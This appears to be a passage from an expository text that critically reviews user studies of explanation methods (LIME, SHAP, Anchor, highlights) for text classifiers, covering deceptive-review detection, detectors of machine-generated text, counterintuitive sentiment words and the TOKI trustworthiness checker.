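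Highlights without the label raised accuracy only slightly, and Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain came from the practice reviews. One of those was a fabricated review with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

Adding highlights to the label seems much more successful, since accuracy rose from 61.9 to 72.5 percent. But the classifier is right far more often than people are, so anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy. Let $m$ be the classifier's accuracy and $T$ the share of its predictions that people follow. If they follow right and wrong predictions equally often, then

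$$\text{human accuracy} = mT + (1-m)(1-T)$$

The formula includes the second term because, with only two labels, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer. Participants with highlights followed 78.7 percent of the predictions. At that rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 71.2 percent, and the participants scored 72.5 percent. These figures imply that they followed about 79 percent of the correct predictions and 74 percent of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two rates in this condition.

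They also tested random highlights. People who saw these followed 73.4 percent of the predictions, significantly more than people who saw only the label. By the same formula, that should raise accuracy to about 67 percent, although random highlights contain no information. Real highlights persuaded people more often than random ones. Lai and Tan take this as evidence that people got useful information from the real highlights, but it may also be that these just looked more sensible. Participants also followed the classifier more often when told that it was 50 percent accurate, which is no better than guessing, than when told nothing about its accuracy.

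This kind of trust is harmful when a classifier relies on a shortcut that fails. Suppose the shortcut misleads the classifier on some group of reviews, so that it labels only 30 percent of them correctly. If people still followed 78.7 percent of its predictions, the highlights that appeared to help in the experiment would lower their accuracy from the 51 percent they achieve alone to about 39 percent.

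### Why "Chicago" makes no sense to readers

"Chicago" was one of the words that marked a review as fabricated, even though the genuine reviews are also about Chicago hotels. According to *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), people who imagine a stay are more likely to name the city than specific places in it. If so, the word is a reasonable sign of fabrication, at least for Chicago hotels. A developer who saw it highlighted would probably think it was a spurious cue, so people can misjudge legitimate cues as well as overlook spurious ones.

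Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering graduate students who thought aloud while learning to recognize fabricated reviews. The twelve who saw example reviews with highlighted words were all confused about why those words mattered and made up their own reasons. Seven relied on memorized words or pattern matching, including one who recited "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

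Two experiments followed, each with 480 participants. In the first, people received a short training and then judged 20 reviews without help. Some read guidelines from earlier research, such as that fabricated reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones more detail about the room's layout. Others studied ten reviews that were chosen at random or by an algorithm and shown with highlights, and one group got both the guidelines and the algorithm's selection. Accuracy after training was around 60 percent. Only the guidelines alone and the random reviews improved accuracy significantly over no training. The combination did not ($p = 0.10$), but 90 percent of the people who received it called it useful, the highest share of any group.

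In the second experiment, everyone received the combined training and most also got help while judging. Highlights in a single color made no significant difference. Highlights in two colors, red for words associated with fabricated reviews and green for words associated with genuine ones, raised accuracy from about 60 to 70 percent. Also showing the predicted label did not improve accuracy significantly further. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend colored highlights to help people while leaving the decision to them.

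But the colors almost reveal the classifier's label. In the study's example, seven of the ten highlighted words are red and three are green, so anyone who counts the colors can get the label without understanding the words. Lai and Tan had left the colors out of the earlier study for this reason. If people were already inferring the label from the colors, we would expect showing them the label to change little, which is what happened.

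The same problem affects a third experiment, which compared explanations of BERT. LIME's highlights helped people more than highlights based on attention weights did, but only LIME's used color to show which label a word supported, so the colors could explain the advantage regardless of which method is more faithful. People also did better with explanations of the linear classifier than with those of BERT, although BERT was more accurate (90.9 percent versus 86.3 percent).

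None of this tests whether people would notice a shortcut. The classifier had correctly labeled all ten reviews in each selected set, so during training participants never saw one of its patterns cause an error.

### Predicting a detector of machine-generated text

A better test of understanding is to ask people what the classifier will predict, even when they think it is wrong. They can't score well by copying a model that is more accurate than they are, because they don't see its answer. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) ran this test with three classifiers that distinguish ChatGPT's answers from answers written by people. The task suits the question well, because few people know which words or constructions indicate that a machine wrote a text.

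The 36 participants were students with a background in computer science, and 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each saw one detector and one explanation method, in four phases:

1. They read a set of texts along with the detector's decisions.
2. They predicted its decisions on a second set.
3. They saw explanations for the first set.
4. They predicted its decisions on the second set again.

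To make the task feasible, the researchers matched every text in the second set with one in the first that had a similar explanation. They compared LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor looks for a rule of the form "if these words are present, the prediction will probably stay the same", and checks it on altered copies of the text. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on average and on a scale from 1 to 5, that they understood the decision and that the explanation would help them predict the detector's decisions.

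| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change | $p$ | Understood the decision | Would help predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | −13.12% | 0.006 | 3.60 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | +3.07% | 0.551 | 3.06 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | +0.67% | 1.000 | 2.57 | 2.51 |

LIME was the only method whose explanations made people measurably worse at predicting the detector's output, yet people rated it the most useful. A developer who chose a method based on which one colleagues found helpful would therefore have chosen LIME.

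These results come from only 216 predictions per method, made by 12 people who each saw 18 texts. With explanations, the LIME group made 21 fewer correct predictions, the SHAP group five more and the Anchor group one more. If the significance test treated the 216 predictions as independent, the $p$-value for LIME is too low, because errors by the same person tend to be correlated. No group repeated the task without explanations, so the effect of practice or fatigue is unknown. Still, accuracy with LIME fell for all three detectors, although none of the three drops was significant individually.

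Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may have mattered, since LIME showed only the ten most influential words while SHAP scored every word. LIME's highlights may also have been wrong, and people may have learned from them anyway. In a separate test, the researchers combined sentences written by people and by ChatGPT in one text and checked whether the top-ranked word came from a sentence of the predicted kind. LIME passed this test 54.6 percent of the time, no better than the 56.5 percent for random scores, while SHAP passed 69.2 percent of the time. Someone who learns a false pattern from LIME's ten highlights and applies it to new texts would do worse than someone who learned no pattern. Showing people only SHAP's ten highest-scoring words would help separate these two possible causes. If people's accuracy fell again, length would be the more likely cause.

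### Explaining why "problems" is a good sign

Participants in the hotel study asked why a word mattered. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) tested whether giving people such reasons helps. They trained simple linear classifiers on Amazon reviews and looked for words whose weights contradict intuition. "Problems" predicts a positive review of car accessories or electronics because satisfied customers write "no problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" predicts a negative review because customers expect a part to fit and mention it mostly when it doesn't.

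To find such words automatically, the researchers had a language model estimate which sentiment each word conveys. Its estimates correlated strongly with people's judgments of 600 words ($\rho = 0.91$). They then selected words for which the estimate was uncertain or disagreed with the classifier.

The study had 300 participants in six groups of 50. Each person judged four of these words, deciding whether a word was a positive or negative sign and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. They also described situations in which reviewers would use the word that way. One group had no help, and the others had one or two of these tools:

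- a pie chart of how many training reviews with the word were positive and negative;
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contain the word;
- short phrases from the reviews, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes".

Without help, people chose the right sentiment half the time, as expected from guessing. They chose the right sentiment and also accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25 percent of their answers. The pie chart significantly improved both figures. However, people who saw only the chart were no better at describing situations in which the word would have that meaning, and they didn't find the tool more understandable or trustworthy than having no tool. People who saw only the example reviews described more valid situations but didn't judge the sentiment significantly better. The phrases improved both sentiment judgments and descriptions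 of situations. Combining the chart with phrases or reviews gave the best results overall, though people didn't become more confident.

Participants could have succeeded with the pie chart without understanding the model, because the chart shows the answer. If 80 percent of the reviews with "problems" are positive, a participant only has to read that off the chart. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a model's behavior "without critically understanding why".

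The study can't show whether the tools help people reject a spurious cue, which is a more serious limitation for anyone looking for shortcuts. Every word in the study was useful evidence on test data, so "yes" was always the right answer to whether an AI system should rely on it. Participants who accepted every word would score perfectly on that question. The pie chart might even lead people to accept a spurious cue. Idahl and colleagues deleted all negative reviews with the word "movie", so in their experiment the chart for "movie" would be entirely positive. That would look like the strongest possible evidence, although it reflects only how the researchers altered the data.

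The phrases could be just as misleading. The search keeps only phrases that clearly convey the sentiment in question, so for "movie" it might return "a wonderful movie" and "best movie of the year". These would give people a plausible reason to accept "movie" as a sign of positive sentiment, even though the phrases are positive because of "wonderful" and "best". People also readily come up with such reasons themselves. Qu and colleagues describe an earlier study that highlighted random words in reviews, where participants invented explanations for why those words were predictive.

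A fair test would mix useful but puzzling words with planted ones and ask people to tell them apart. This would be harder than choosing between gender and profession in the SHIFT experiment, because neither "problems" nor "movie" seems an obvious reason to call a review positive, and only one of them is planted.

### Checking highlighted words automatically

Even if people could judge highlights reliably, reading thousands of them would be impractical. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reader with a program called TOKI, which checks whether the words behind a correct prediction are related to the predicted class.

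In one of their examples, a BERT classifier correctly labeled an Amazon review negative. LIME gave high scores to "back", "the", "anything" and "through", none of which expresses an opinion. Removing some of these words changed the prediction to positive, although the review still said the book was too slow. Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a favorable review changed its prediction to negative. These edits confirmed that LIME had highlighted a real shortcut in this case.

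TOKI first builds a list of keywords for each class. It collects the highlighted words from correct predictions on the training data and uses embeddings to group those with similar meanings. It then keeps the groups whose average embedding is close enough to that of the class name. The researchers set the threshold for closeness by comparing about 32,000 pairs of synonyms with as many random pairs of words.

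For a new prediction, the program compares each highlighted word $w_i$ with the words it collected for that class. If the most similar one is a keyword, the word counts as related and $r_i = 1$. Otherwise $r_i = 0$. With $s_i$ for the importance scores, the prediction counts as trustworthy if

$$\sum_i s_i r_i \;\geq\; \sum_i s_i (1 - r_i)$$

Suppose the highlighted words in a negative review are "awful" with a score of 0.30, "slow" with 0.15, "the" with 0.25 and "through" with 0.30. If the first two count as related, the related words add up to 0.45 and the others to 0.55, so the program marks the prediction as untrustworthy. It decides which words are related by a vote across six kinds of embedding, because any one may have its own biases.

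Nguyen Tung and colleagues compared the results with human judgments of about 8,000 predictions. The table shows the results for TOKI when it uses LIME as its explanation method. The columns for a program that always answers "trustworthy" and for the share of correct warnings are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Data | Predictions | TOKI's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "trustworthy" | Untrustworthy predictions caught | Warnings that were right |
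|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 358 | 93.0% | 86.9% | 63.8% | 79% |
| Posts about mental health | 1,945 | 87.8% | 62.0% | 77.5% | 89% |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 93.3% | 90.8% | 66.1% | 63% |
| Software issue reports | 2,232 | 95.8% | 98.0% | 68.9% | 28% |
| Mixed set of six tasks | 245 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 73.7% | 50% |

The accuracy figures are high mainly because most predictions were trustworthy. A program that never gave a warning would have been more accurate than TOKI on software issues and equally accurate on the mixed set. TOKI is useful because it catches between 64 and 78 percent of the predictions people distrusted. But when those predictions are rare, most of its warnings can still be false, as happened with the software issues.

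The baseline, the classifier's own confidence, was a poor guide to which predictions could be trusted. Depending on the dataset, between 2 and 29 percent of the confident predictions were untrustworthy. According to the paper's abstract, TOKI was 142 percent more accurate than this baseline, but the largest relative gain in accuracy in the published results is 46 percent.

All these figures measure agreement with people's judgments of whether the highlights looked reasonable, that is, of their plausibility. For the mental health posts and the hate speech data, a prediction counted as trustworthy if annotators had marked at least half of the highlighted words as reasons for the label. TOKI can therefore detect a cue that looks irrelevant, such as "through", but by design it accepts a spurious cue that looks relevant.

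Negation in natural language inference is probably such a cue. "Not" and "never" are obviously connected to contradiction, so an embedding may well place them near the class name, even though a classifier that relies on them is using a shortcut. Terms for religious or ethnic groups could similarly pass as related to hate speech because they often occur in texts about it. Conversely, the program might wrongly flag "Chicago" in a fabricated hotel review because the city's name has no apparent connection to lying. The reported experiments include no separate results for cues like these.

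Researchers could measure this weakness by planting cues. For example, they could train one news classifier on data where every article containing "team" is labeled "sports", even if it is about business, and train a second on data where an unrelated word such as "through" determines the label. After confirming that each classifier relies on its planted word, they could count how often TOKI gives a warning. They could also show the same highlights to people, who would probably suspect "through" but not "team".
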